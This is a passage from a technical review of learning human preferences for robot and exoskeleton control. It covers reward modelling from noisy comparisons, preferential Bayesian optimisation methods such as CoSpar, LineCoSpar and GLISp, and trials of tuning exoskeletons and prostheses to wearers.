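Pooling answers from several people creates a misspecified model even if each person follows the formula. Suppose 60% of users always want fast steps and 40% always want steady ones. The pooled answers favour fast steps 60% of the time. Fitting the formula to these pooled answers describes a single hesitant user with a mild preference for speed, a utility gap of 0.41c, because such a person would produce the same frequencies. A robot trained on this reward may always take fast steps, which is the wrong gait for 40% of users.

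Collecting answers from more people doesn't correct a wrong model of human choice. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) splits the average answer into the true choice probability, a systematic deviation and random noise. With 100 sources instead of one, the noise falls to a tenth, but the deviation doesn't shrink. Its analysis therefore assumes that the deviations add up to no more than a fixed amount over all rounds. A constant bias of 0.1 in the choice probability would add up to 100 after 1,000 rounds and eventually exceed any fixed limit.

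The opposite approach, learning a separate reward for every user, needs many answers from each user and produces many policies to check. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that US rules for medical exoskeletons require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, which would be a heavy burden for individually learned policies. They propose a small number of representative rewards instead. Their method, PREC, first trains a network on everyone's movement data without using labels. It then alternates between assigning each user to the reward that best explains their labels and refitting each reward to its group's labels. Users outside the group keep a small weight in the refitting, so that a reward with few users doesn't fit mistakes in their labels. Kim and colleagues prove that a measure of fit never gets worse as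 PREC runs, but not that PREC finds the right groups.

The experiments with PREC used four simulated walking robots and 30 scripted users, who labelled single clips as good or bad instead of comparing them. With 50 labels per user and five groups, PREC scored 0.54 on a standard measure of how well the groups separate people with different preferences, where 1 is the maximum. The next best method scored 0.27. With only two groups, PREC scored 0.64 and the next best method scored 0.62.

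On all four robots, policies trained on three or five representative rewards also satisfied users better than policies trained on one pooled reward or on a separate reward for each user. They did better on average satisfaction, on the average among the worst-off 30%, and on a measure that penalises inequality. The pattern largely persisted with 16% or 28% of the labels corrupted. But grouping can still leave some users poorly served. On the four-legged Ant robot, the worst-off users averaged only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for all users. Real people may also fall less neatly into groups than the scripted users in these tests, whose tastes were all weighted mixtures of three features.

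### Leaving room for false answers

An algorithm can also allow for some wrong answers without modelling how people make them. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with all the rewards a neural network can represent and uses people's answers to rule some out. If every answer is correct, the algorithm can discard any reward that disagrees with even one, but under that rule a single wrong answer would permanently eliminate the true reward.

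One solution is to process answers in batches and allow for a chosen share of false ones. With batches of ten and an allowance of 20%, the algorithm keeps a candidate reward if it agrees with at least eight answers in each batch. If no batch contains more than two false answers, the true reward always meets this threshold, so the algorithm never removes it. This guarantee holds regardless of which answers are false or why. However, allowing for false answers means that each batch eliminates fewer wrong candidates, so the person will probably have to answer more questions.

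Xie and colleagues compared the method with a standard one based on the choice formula, using a simulated labeller whose answers they flipped at random. The table gives scores under the true reward, averaged over five runs. The last column shows the score of a robot controlled with the true reward.

| Task | Method | No false answers | 30% false answers | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | Standard | 143 | 43 | 149 |
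| | Batch cutting | 138 | 111 | |
| Walking | Standard | 444 | 277 | 473 |
| | Batch cutting | 459 | 417 | |
| Humanoid standing up | Standard | 107 | 69 | 210 |
| | Batch cutting | 135 | 107 | |

These tests suited the theorem because the researchers set the allowance equal to the actual share of false answers and flipped that share within each batch. Real mistakes aren't spread so evenly across batches. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a batch of ten will contain more than two false answers about a third of the time. With a 20% allowance, the true reward has only about a 2% chance of surviving ten such batches. A larger allowance helps, and in one test an allowance of 30% did little harm when 20% of the answers were false. But the engineer has to choose the allowance without knowing the real error rate.

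The method also presents people with pairs that the surviving rewards rank differently. As learning goes on, these will tend to be close calls, where people make the most mistakes. A modest allowance also won't protect against the short-sighted exoskeleton wearer, who gives the wrong answer 88% of the time when early comfort conflicts with later effort. If a batch contains many such pairs, the algorithm will discard the true reward.

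### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the model better, rather than fitting the model to people. They taught participants the rewards of a delivery game, so that everyone had the same goal, and then tried three ways of getting them to judge routes by partial return or by regret. One group saw the relevant score next to each route. Another learned to calculate it. A third saw only a change in the wording of the question, which was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. Control groups received no such help.

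| Method | Intended rule | People (treated/control) | Answers closer to the rule? | Better learned rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 10/10 | No | Yes |
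| Changing the question | Partial return | 9/9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | 9/9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing participants the score worked for both rules, but it requires the true reward, which nobody has in practice, so training is more realistic. After training in partial return, participants followed the rule more closely, but the algorithm still learned worse rewards from their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return. An engineer who trains people to fit a model should therefore pick one under which the reward can be identified.

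Changing the question takes little effort, but its effects are hard to predict. In a version of the game with random teleports, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to judge each route by its outcome, including luck. The question instead moved answers significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

All of these experiments used simple grid games, most with about ten people per group. The researchers could check the learned rewards only because they had taught participants the true reward. An engineer does not know an exoskeleton wearer's true reward, and so could not easily tell whether training had changed only how the wearer answers or also what they want from the device.

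## Tuning a controller by comparing its settings

Engineers who tune a controller by hand try one combination of settings after another until the machine behaves well. Bayesian optimisation automates this search when running many trials is impractical. It estimates how well every combination would work, including untried ones, and uses those estimates to choose the next trial. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that did this on real hardware, and explains the method with a cart that has to balance a pole. In this example, the engineer chooses the form of the controller, designs a 30-second test, limits one gain to values between −10 and −2, and writes a cost function that weights each of the four state variables by 10 and the motor command by 1.

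Preferential Bayesian optimisation removes only the last of these steps. A person compares trials instead, and the algorithm estimates the utilities behind the answers.

### One round of the search

Before the first answer, the algorithm needs some idea of which utilities are plausible. This prior is usually a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. Under it, the utilities of any list of settings follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the utilities of two settings x and x′ vary together, and the usual choice is

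$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here, s is the typical size of a utility and ℓ is the length scale. Settings one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, and settings three length scales apart have almost none. An answer about one setting therefore also changes the estimates for its neighbours.

After each answer, the algorithm combines the prior with the choice formula. If the person chose w_i over l_i in query i, and K is the matrix of kernel values, the most probable utilities minimise

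$$S(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\left(1+\exp\left(-\frac{u(w_i)-u(l_i)}{c}\right)\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^{\top}K^{-1}u .$$

The first term is small when the utilities agree with the answers, and the second grows as the utilities become less plausible under the prior.

Suppose an exoskeleton wearer tries two settings, A and B, that are far enough apart for their utilities to be independent. Let s = 1 and c = 1, so that both utilities start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The wearer prefers A. By symmetry, the most probable utilities are now +a for A and −a for B, and the function to minimise is

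$$S = \ln\left(1+e^{-2a}\right) + a^2 .$$

Its slope is zero when a = 1/(1 + e^{2a}). At a = 0.30 the right-hand side is 0.35, which is larger than a, and at a = 0.35 it is 0.33, which is smaller. The two sides are equal at about a = 0.34, so one answer moves the estimates to +0.34 and −0.34.

The algorithm also has to update its uncertainty about the utilities. Their exact distribution is no longer normal, so most methods use the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on the most probable utilities, with a spread that depends on how sharply S curves there. In the example, the variance of the gap between the utilities of A and B falls from 2 to 1.38, while the variance of their sum stays at 2 because comparisons give information only about differences.

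Thompson sampling is one way to choose the next trial. The algorithm draws one complete set of utilities at random from the updated distribution and picks the setting with the highest drawn value. After the single answer above, A would have the higher value in about 72% of draws and B in the other 28%. A setting that has a low estimate based on little evidence still gets an occasional trial, but gets fewer as the evidence against it grows. Untried settings can also be picked. One that lies a single length scale from A and far from B already has an estimated utility of 0.20. The wearer walks with the chosen setting and compares it with an earlier one, and then the next round begins.

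### A million combinations

*Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) used this procedure in an algorithm called CoSpar, which updates its estimate for every point on a grid of settings. With ten values per parameter, two parameters give 100 combinations and six give a million. With six parameters, the matrix K would have a trillion entries, and the algorithm would have to invert it while the wearer waited. CoSpar was already inconveniently slow with four parameters and unusable with five.

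The same group's next algorithm, LineCoSpar, searches one line at a time. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, describe each round as follows:

1. Draw a line in a random direction through the setting that currently has the highest estimated utility, and mark evenly spaced points on it.
2. Update the utilities of these points and of every setting that already appears in the data.
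3. Pick the next trial from this short list by Thompson sampling.
4. Ask the wearer to compare it with the previous trial.

Moving along a line through the space of six parameters changes several of them together in fixed proportions, for example lengthening the step while shortening its duration. With ten points per line, the list has at most 68 settings in the thirtieth round, regardless of the number of parameters. Because every line passes through the current favourite, the search keeps returning to good regions.

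This solves the problem of computing time, but thirty comparisons still yield at most thirty bits about a very large space. The search works best if only a few combinations of parameters matter. Tucker and colleagues expect some such structure in walking, where a person who likes short steps may also like quick ones. In *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) object that complex problems may lack this structure. Their methods search near the best setting found so far and either adjust the size of the search region or estimate which direction increases utility. In their tests on artificial functions and simulated control tasks, local search worked especially well when there were many parameters and utility had steep peaks. Methods that search the whole space remained competitive when there were few parameters and utility changed smoothly. Local search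 often had lower cumulative regret.

Menn and colleagues also report that newer rules for choosing queries outperform Thompson sampling. One of them, EUBO, selects the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility.

### Suggestions and labels

Besides saying which of two gaits was better, a wearer can often suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step. This is called coactive feedback. LineCoSpar records it as a preference for the suggested setting over the one just tried, even though nobody has walked with the suggested setting yet.

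Ordinal labels are ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The model places thresholds on the utility scale and gives the probability of each label as

$$P(\text{label } o \mid u) = g\left(\frac{b_o-u}{c_o}\right) - g\left(\frac{b_{o-1}-u}{c_o}\right), \qquad g(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where b_{o−1} and b_o are the thresholds on either side of label o, and c_o is the noise. With thresholds at −1 and 1 and c_o = 1, a setting with utility 0.5 has a 38% chance of the label "good", 44% of "neutral" and 18% of "bad". Unlike comparisons, labels can show that a wearer dislikes every setting.

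Suggestions and labels are both less reliable than comparisons. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022), whose *POLAR* software toolbox combines all three, give the example of a wearer who asks for a faster gait and then finds it uncomfortable. They recommend assuming more noise for suggestions than for comparisons, and the most for labels.

POLAR can also map a person's preferences across settings instead of searching for the best one. It then picks the trial whose answer should be most informative, while avoiding settings the person would probably rate below a chosen label. A search for the best setting gives little information about the settings it rejects. In one CoSpar simulation, the estimate after 150 rounds had a sharp peak at the right place but did not match the true preferences elsewhere. An engineer who wants to know how much worse the second-best gait is, or how a wearer would rate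 a new one, needs the mapping version.

### Tests in simulation

The researchers first tested these algorithms on functions with known peaks so they could measure how close each search came to the peak. A program compared function values in place of a person.

The CoSpar tests used 100 random functions of two parameters, with 150 trials on each, and compared three ways of asking for preferences. Presenting two new settings per round gives 75 comparisons, comparing each new setting with the previous one gives 149, and presenting three at a time and asking about every pair gives 150. The search was slowest with the fewest comparisons, and suggestions helped under all three schemes. Comparing each gait with the previous one therefore uses an exoskeleton wearer's walking time efficiently, provided the wearer can remember how the previous gait felt.

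LineCoSpar's main tests used the Hartmann functions, standard benchmarks with several peaks, in three and six dimensions. Over 100 runs on the three-dimensional version, it reached high values faster than CoSpar. Part of the gain may come from a second change, which replaced CoSpar's choice formula with one that assigns a higher probability to mistakes on easy comparisons. CoSpar could not run on the six-dimensional version.

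The team then added noise to the answers on the six-dimensional function, using the choice formula with different values of c. LineCoSpar performed well up to about c = 0.5, where the simulated person picks the better setting only 55% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.1. The function's highest value is about 3.3, so this person recognises large improvements but mostly guesses about small ones. The test covers only random mistakes, not a consistent bias such as judging a walk by its first minute.

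A third test estimated how many trials a human session would need. On 100 random functions with the same six parameters as the exoskeleton, LineCoSpar found high values in about 20 rounds when it received suggestions. That figure is probably optimistic. As Tucker and colleagues write the formula, each function is linear, so the best setting is always in a corner of the search region and the direction in which to adjust each parameter never changes. The program also suggested only real improvements, which a person cannot guarantee.

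With POLAR, the group ran 50 simulations for each combination of answer types. Each additional type improved the results, both for finding the best setting and for mapping preferences.

### Fitting a surface without probabilities

GLISp, which Bemporad and Piga (2019) introduced in *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions*, dispenses with the probability distribution. It builds the estimated utility from one bump around each setting tried so far:

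$$\hat u(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i\,\phi\left(\epsilon\,\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2\right).$$

In the versions that Bemporad and Piga tested, φ falls from 1 at the centre of a bump towards 0 far away, and ε sets the bump's width. The algorithm chooses the heights β so that the winner of each comparison scores higher than the loser by at least a margin σ. If the answers conflict, it allows some comparisons to miss the margin and penalises each miss in proportion to the shortfall. A second, small penalty keeps the heights from growing. Finding the heights is then a convex optimisation problem, which computers solve quickly.

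The two approaches treat repeated answers differently. The table shows both applied to settings A and B from the example above, with σ = 1 for GLISp and a light penalty on the heights.

| Answers so far | Gaussian process: A / B | GLISp: A / B |
|---|---|---|
| One for A | +0.34 / −0.34 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
| Two for A | +0.52 / −0.52 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
| Ten for A | +1.06 / −1.06 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
| Two for A, one for B | +0.20 / −0.20 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
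| One for each | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

For a single pair, GLISp in effect takes a majority vote. It therefore needs no formula for how often people make mistakes, but it does not use the frequency of mistakes to estimate how much better A is. The order of the settings may be enough for choosing one.

GLISp's basic rule for choosing the next trial adds the estimated utility to a bonus that is zero at settings already tried and grows with distance from them. Because the bonus does not depend on the estimate, the search still spreads out when the estimate is poor. The person always compares the new setting with the best one so far.

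Bemporad and Piga compared GLISp with an early form of preferential Bayesian optimisation on ten standard functions with two to eight variables, running each 20 times. They report that GLISp came closer to the best value and usually needed less computing time. On the eight-variable function, GLISp took 68 seconds and the other method took 306, although the two were about equal on the six-variable Hartmann function. The answers in these tests contained no mistakes. They also tuned an image classifier for a simulated user whose judgment of each option varied randomly by up to 15%. After 40 trials, GLISp reached a score of 2,244 (lower is better), compared with 2,585 for the untuned classifier and 2,201 for the best known setting.

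They also warn against using the fitted surface to predict preferences between arbitrary settings, because the algorithm shapes the surface to find its peak. Of the later variants, *C-GLISp* (2021) handles constraints that the engineer does not know in advance, and *GLISp-r* (2022) adds a proof of convergence.

### Combining answers with measurements

All these methods ignore the robot's sensors when they estimate utility, which wastes information if the person's comfort depends on something measurable. *Regularized GLISp for sensor-guided human-in-the-loop optimization* (Cercola, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2025) lets an engineer list measurements that probably matter, such as a car's vertical acceleration. The algorithm learns a weight for each measurement and penalises the difference between their weighted sum and GLISp's fitted surface. It sets the size of this penalty by checking how well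 the result predicts held-out answers.

In ten runs on a function of seven variables, the average final error was 0.28 with the extra information and 1.90 without it. In a simulated car going over a bump at 30 km/h, with two dampers to tune, the extra information cut the error to about a tenth. Both tests suited the method because the engineer's guess had the same form as the simulated user's true objective and lacked only the weights. In a third test, the user also cared about the tyres losing grip, which the guess left out, and the method still finished with a lower average error than plain GLISp.

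In *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026) tuned five weights in an automated car's trajectory planner. The weights penalise acceleration, braking, cornering forces and two kinds of jerk. To prepare the search before collecting any preferences, the algorithm ran 100 simulated drives and scored each by how closely it resembled the driving of a group of people. A simulated passenger, with preferences modelled on one other driver, then compared pairs of drives.

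Theiner and colleagues tried two ways of combining the sources. The first models a passenger's utility as the simulated score plus a correction learned from comparisons. The second treats the score and the utility as related functions and estimates how closely they are related. Over five trials, both did better than comparisons alone. The comparison-only search needed 10 to 15 queries, or 20 to 30 drives, to match what the other two had achieved before asking the passenger anything. The first method was more consistent than the second, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of estimating the relation from so little data.

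How many queries the method saves depends on how well the simulated score predicts the passenger's taste. Here both the score and the taste came from recordings of people driving, but a real passenger may not want a car to drive as people do. The method also needs a model of the car and a model of what people like, which comparisons were supposed to make unnecessary. Errors in these models do less harm than usual because the passenger's answers can correct them, but a misleading score would require extra queries.

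### What the engineer still supplies

Somebody has to design the controller before anyone can tune it. LineCoSpar, for example, chooses only from a library of gaits that engineers computed in advance from the exoskeleton's equations of motion. The number of settings also has to stay small. Most of the hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed tuned fewer than ten.

The engineer also sets bounds on each parameter. For LineCoSpar's exoskeleton, the step length could vary from 8 to 18 centimetres and the step duration from 0.85 to 1.15 seconds. Bounds that are too wide waste trials, but if they are too narrow, they exclude the best setting, and comparisons between permitted settings may not reveal this. One of the six people who tried the system ended up with a step of 17.7 centimetres, near the upper bound, and might have preferred a longer one.

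The engineer also makes less visible assumptions about how smooth the utility is and how consistent the person is. Tucker and colleagues fixed the length scale at 0.15 for every parameter and set s to 0.01 and c to 0.005. Under these values, a person comparing two unrelated settings with a typical utility gap would pick the better one about 94% of the time. If real wearers are less consistent, the algorithm will give early answers too much weight and may settle on a setting too soon.

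Finally, these methods assume that the utility stays fixed during the session. An answer from the first minute counts as much as one from the last, although a new exoskeleton wearer is still learning to walk in the device. If the wearer prefers A to B in the first five comparisons but, after getting used to the device, prefers B in the next five, the estimates return to zero, as they would for someone who had been indifferent throughout. Tucker and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work. An engineer could give older answers less weight, but would have to decide how quickly they go out of date.

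## Doing without a model of the person

Exoskeletons are the application where comparisons are most likely to replace a model of the person. How much they replace depends on how engineers would otherwise choose the exoskeleton's settings.

### Three older ways to choose the assistance

The simplest way to control an exoskeleton without a model of the wearer is to copy the torque that human joints produce. Researchers have published curves of this torque over a stride, and an engineer can scale one down for the motors. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces a hip torque of up to 100 newton-metres in either direction to 15, because an exoskeleton typically supplies about 15% of the body's own torque.

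Another way is musculoskeletal simulation, which uses a computer model of the limbs and muscles to search for the assistance that most reduces muscle effort.

Engineers can also measure the wearer's metabolic cost, the rate at which the body uses energy. A mask records the oxygen that the wearer consumes and the carbon dioxide that they breathe out, both in millilitres per minute. Liu and colleagues convert these to watts per kilogram of body mass m with the formula

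$$P = \frac{0.278\,\dot V_{\mathrm{O_2}} + 0.075\,\dot V_{\mathrm{CO_2}}}{m}.$$

In human-in-the-loop optimisation, an algorithm adjusts the device during use to lower the walker's rate of energy use, which is estimated from oxygen consumption and carbon dioxide production. For example, a 70-kilogram walker who consumes 1,000 millilitres of oxygen and produces 850 of carbon dioxide each minute uses about 4.9 W/kg. The method needs no muscle equations, so engineers could do without that part of the model before they started asking for preferences.

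Measuring metabolic cost is slow, however, because the body takes minutes to respond to a new setting and the readings are noisy. *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* (Welker, Voloshina and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier exoskeleton protocol that took 64 minutes of walking to tune four parameters. It had four rounds, each testing eight settings for two minutes per setting.

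A wearer can compare two settings in under a minute without a mask. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* that researchers who could measure every relevant factor would still not know how to weight them. Preferences avoid this problem because the wearer weighs effort against comfort and balance without a formula.

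However, the engineer still supplies the template. Liu et al. and Schäfer et al. both based the general shape of their torque curves on the human hip, and the wearers adjusted a few points on the curves.

### Five trials with exoskeletons

Tucker and colleagues tested LineCoSpar on Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 powered joints that moves the wearer's legs. Metabolic cost doesn't indicate comfort here because the wearer doesn't need to exert effort to walk. Six able-bodied volunteers, all new to exoskeletons, each tried 30 gaits that differed in six settings, which took about an hour. Each volunteer then compared the algorithm's best gait with random ones four times, without knowing that this part was a test. Four people preferred the algorithm's gait every time, one preferred it three times and one only once. Four comparisons per person are few, since someone choosing at random would pick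 the algorithm's gait all four times in one test out of 16.

The team also looked for a formula that could explain the choices. They treated the wearer and machine as an inverted pendulum, a mass balanced above the foot:

$$\ddot x = \frac{g}{z_0}\,(x-p).$$

Here x is the position of the centre of mass, p is the point where the ground's force acts on the foot, g is gravity and z₀ is the height of the centre of mass. If x stays directly above p, the body doesn't accelerate and is balanced at every moment, which is called static stability. In a more dynamic gait, the body falls forward and the next step catches it.

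One formula favoured static gaits by penalising the distance between x and p. It predicted all of the fifth volunteer's preferences but only half of the first's. Another favoured dynamic gaits by penalising the distance between the swinging foot and its next foothold. It predicted all of the first volunteer's preferences but only 12.5% of the fifth's. Tucker and colleagues describe the fifth volunteer as the only outlier, although the static formula also predicted the sixth volunteer's preferences better than the dynamic one did (75% against 37.5%). A gait designed with either formula would have suited at least one of the six volunteers badly.

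An ankle exoskeleton has fewer settings but leaves more of the walking to the wearer. In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons*, Lee, Shetty and colleagues (2023) tuned four settings. An evolutionary algorithm proposed candidates, a neural network ranked them, and the wearer compared the most promising. Wearers preferred the final settings to random ones 88% of the time, and their preferred settings stabilised after 43 queries on average. The network had already learned from other users' preferences, so the method replaces equations for the body with a statistical model of what people like. Schäfer and colleagues calculate that their participants spent about two-thirds as long on each setting as Lee's did. That suggests about 28 seconds per setting for Lee's method, or roughly 40 minutes for 43 queries.

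Other researchers have tried using far fewer answers. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, asked eight people for 12 comparisons each. In each comparison, the person walked for 20 seconds with one torque profile, 5 seconds without assistance and 20 seconds with another, so the walking took about nine minutes in total. The algorithm learned a weighted sum of six features, such as the size and timing of the torque peaks, and used it to choose among 40 random profiles.

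In their final test, each person compared the chosen profile with an altered version of it, which was harder than comparing it with random settings. Most people still preferred the original, but four of the eight did not when the researchers changed how quickly the torque rose to its peak. Ramella and colleagues conclude that people care less about the rise once the peak has the right size and timing.

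The permitted range may also have limited the result. All eight people ended up with an early peak in the torque that pushes the leg back. It came at 10.9% of the stride on average, and the range was 10% to 20%, so some of them might have preferred it even earlier. The weighted sum can't show whether they would have, because a linear utility is always highest at a limit of the range.

Liu and colleagues returned to comparing tuned profiles with random ones, using a hip exoskeleton with six settings: the timing and torque of three points on the curve. Their algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimated utility and draws most candidates from the region where the estimates are high. Five able-bodied people who already knew the device completed 20 comparisons at each of three walking speeds. A session, including the final test, took about 21 minutes. The participants chose the tuned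 profile over a random one 90.7% of the time, and most exceptions occurred when the two profiles were similar.

In the trial by Schäfer and colleagues, eleven people with no exoskeleton experience searched for their own preferred settings, using a thumbstick to adjust four timings in the torque curve of a hip exoskeleton. They stopped when they found what they liked, which took 10.9 minutes on average and never more than 16.2. The typical participant tried about 30 settings, though one tried 111. In 97.5% of adjustments, they changed only one timing, and some explored in only one direction from the starting value. An algorithm could search more evenly, so the researchers recommend combining algorithmic search with the wearer's judgment.

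The participants' preferred timings differed by up to 22.5% of a stride, so a single setting would probably not have suited everyone. With their chosen settings, they used 16.6% less energy than with the device on but producing no torque.

They also felt less in control of their own walking. Schäfer and colleagues measured this sense of agency with a short questionnaire scored from 0 to 1, and the average fell from 0.80 with no torque to 0.49 with the preferred assistance. In an earlier study of machine-assisted reaching, it had fallen by only 0.08 when the help was correct and by 0.20 when it was wrong. The wearers may have had too little time to learn how the device would move with them. They also couldn't choose gentler help, because the researchers had fixed the peak torque at 12 newton-metres, so even the timing they liked best could leave them feeling less in control.

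### What the savings are measured against

A device that saves energy compared with wearing it switched off may save much less compared with not wearing it. At 0.6 metres per second, participants in Liu and colleagues' study used 4.9 W/kg without the exoskeleton and 4.5 W/kg with its assistance. The reported saving over the unpowered device implies that they used about 5.3 W/kg when wearing it switched off. The table lists the two comparisons separately.

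| Test | Saving compared with wearing the device without assistance | Saving compared with no device |
|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and colleagues, treadmill | 16.6% | 13.1% (estimated) |
| Liu and colleagues, treadmill at 0.6 m/s | 14.5% | 8.6% |
| Same device at 1.0 m/s | 14.6% | 9.3% |
| Same device at 1.4 m/s | 15.4% | 13.0% |
| Same device, 800 metres outdoors | 8.6% | 4.5% |

Schäfer and colleagues did not measure walking without the device, but estimated the energy it takes by subtracting 0.15 W/kg for the weight of the hardware. Liu and colleagues did measure it, but only two or three people took part in their energy tests. Their abstract describes both a 14.5–15.4% saving in energy and a 6.7–31.5% reduction in muscle activity as improvements over "unassisted walking", but the energy saving is relative to walking with the device unpowered, and the muscle reduction is relative to walking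 without the device.

Neither column shows how much the tuning contributed, because any reasonable push at the hip might save some energy. Schäfer and colleagues shifted each preferred timing by 4% and 8% of a stride and found no significant change in energy use. They did not measure energy use at the shared starting setting, so participants may have already had some of the 16.6% saving before they adjusted the timing with the thumbstick.

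Liu and colleagues came closer to answering this by comparing tuned profiles with random ones in two people. Peak muscle activity was 19.0% higher with the random profiles at 0.6 metres per second and 22.8% higher at 1.0. This suggests that tuning helped, though a good engineer would start with something better than a random profile. Comparing the tuned setting with a competent default would be more useful to someone deciding whether to offer tuning.

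### When the preferred setting is not the best one

Welker and colleagues made this more demanding comparison with a powered ankle-foot prosthesis. In one of their case studies, a man with a below-knee amputation compared settings after 23-second walks. Each round tested five settings over 11 walks so that he could compare every pair directly. An evolutionary algorithm used the results to choose the next round's settings.

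Afterwards, he ranked three controllers, which he could request in any order. He put the search's starting setting first, a generic controller second and the optimised controller last. He called the optimised controller "too passive" and the starting one "just right". This is a single case, and he may have started close to his ideal, but the search ended on a setting he liked less than the one it started from.

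In another test, the researchers adjusted the prosthesis while two participants walked and told them what they wanted. They then measured the energy cost of these settings alongside three alternatives:

| Controller or prosthesis | Participant 1 (W/kg) | Participant 5 (W/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic controller | 3.07 | 4.12 |
| Optimised for metabolic cost | 3.23 | 4.14 |
| Tuned in conversation | 3.50 | 4.36 |
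| Participant's own prosthesis | 3.40 | 3.67 |

Both men used the most energy with the settings chosen in conversation. They commented on the controllers without knowing which one they were using. Participant 1 found his own choice "comfortable from the start", but said it "didn't feel good later". Participant 5 complained that the settings he had helped to choose had "definitely not enough push-off".

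Participant 1's remark resembles the case of the wearer who judges a ten-minute walk by its first minute. Most of the exoskeleton trials above relied on impressions formed in 20 or 30 seconds, and a final test with equally short walks would repeat the error. A high validation score from such a test therefore shows that the search found what people like at first. Researchers would need hour-long walks to learn what people like after an hour.

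In these case studies, optimising for metabolic energy use failed, as optimising for preference had. Across eight cases with several kinds of controller, people used less energy with the optimised controller than with the generic one in three cases and more in five. The largest saving was 3.5%, barely above the measurement error of 2–3%. Welker and colleagues suggest several explanations: people with an amputation can't feel or directly control the joint that the algorithm is adjusting, they may care more about avoiding a fall or a painful socket than about saving energy, and their bodies may need much longer to learn a new device. A method that works for able-bodied volunteers may therefore fail for people with an amputation.

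Even for able-bodied people, preference and energy use can diverge. People generally move in ways that save energy, but Schäfer and colleagues point out that people also use extra energy for other goals, such as saving time or resting a tired muscle. In their study, energy use stayed nearly flat on either side of each preferred timing, whereas it should have risen if participants had cared only about energy. The researchers suggest that comfort also influenced the choices, although the tested range may have been too narrow to show a rise.

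The right objective depends on what the device is for. Someone who wants to walk further may accept a less comfortable gait that saves energy, while someone who fears falling may spend more energy to feel secure. Schäfer and colleagues suggest combining the two objectives. The wearer would quickly find a comfortable region, and a short metabolic search would refine the settings within it. The engineer would then have to decide how much comfort to give up for each watt saved, which is the weighting problem that preferences were supposed to solve.

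### Wearers who are still learning

People's bodies adapt to a device while the algorithm is learning about them. Schäfer and colleagues cite an exoskeleton study in which participants needed about 109 minutes of walking, spread over several days, before further training stopped producing significant energy savings. In another study they cite, two half-hour training sessions added 8.6% to the energy saving. Their own participants had walked with the exoskeleton for only about five minutes before tuning it, so they chose their settings long before they had fully adapted.

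Practice can also distort individual comparisons. Suppose a wearer compares each new gait with the one before, and two gaits are equally good. If practice alone makes the later gait feel better by half of the noise scale c, the choice formula gives a 62% chance that the wearer will prefer it. The algorithm will attribute to the setting an improvement that came from practice. Repeating the comparison in the opposite order reduces this error but doubles the amount of walking.

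Reversing the order does not help when the wearer has learned to use one particular setting. A person who has spent an hour with early assistance may have adjusted their stride to it, so that late assistance feels wrong for the first few minutes even if it would eventually suit them better. Only a longer trial can reveal this. Welker and colleagues extended each test from two minutes to ten for a single prosthesis user. The setting that looked best after two minutes was still best after ten in only half of the rounds. Even with the longer trials, the final optimised controller used 7.2% more energy than the generic one.

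The evolutionary algorithm that Welker and colleagues used bases each new round on the latest results, so old impressions matter less than they do in Bayesian optimisation. But it also discards information, which is a drawback when every answer requires the person to walk again.

A more sophisticated algorithm could estimate how quickly the wearer is learning and correct for it, but that would require a model of human learning, which is another model of the person. Retuning the device every few weeks may be simpler. This would be practical with preferences, which take about 11 minutes a session, but hardly so with breathing measurements, which take an hour.

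### Controllers trained on simulated bodies

Some researchers have tried to remove the model of the body, but others have obtained impressive results by making it more detailed. In *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a hip exoskeleton's controller without human experiments, using reinforcement learning on a simulated musculoskeletal model moving with a model of the device.

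Luo and colleagues report that, on the real device, the controller reduced metabolic energy use by 24.3% in walking, 13.1% in running and 15.4% in stair climbing, and switched between these activities automatically. A preference-tuned controller usually has settings for one activity at a time, and Liu and colleagues had to repeat their search at each walking speed. These results come from able-bodied people. University of Michigan Robotics' *Simulation training improves performance in robotic exoskeletons* describes tests with older adults and people with cerebral palsy as early-stage.

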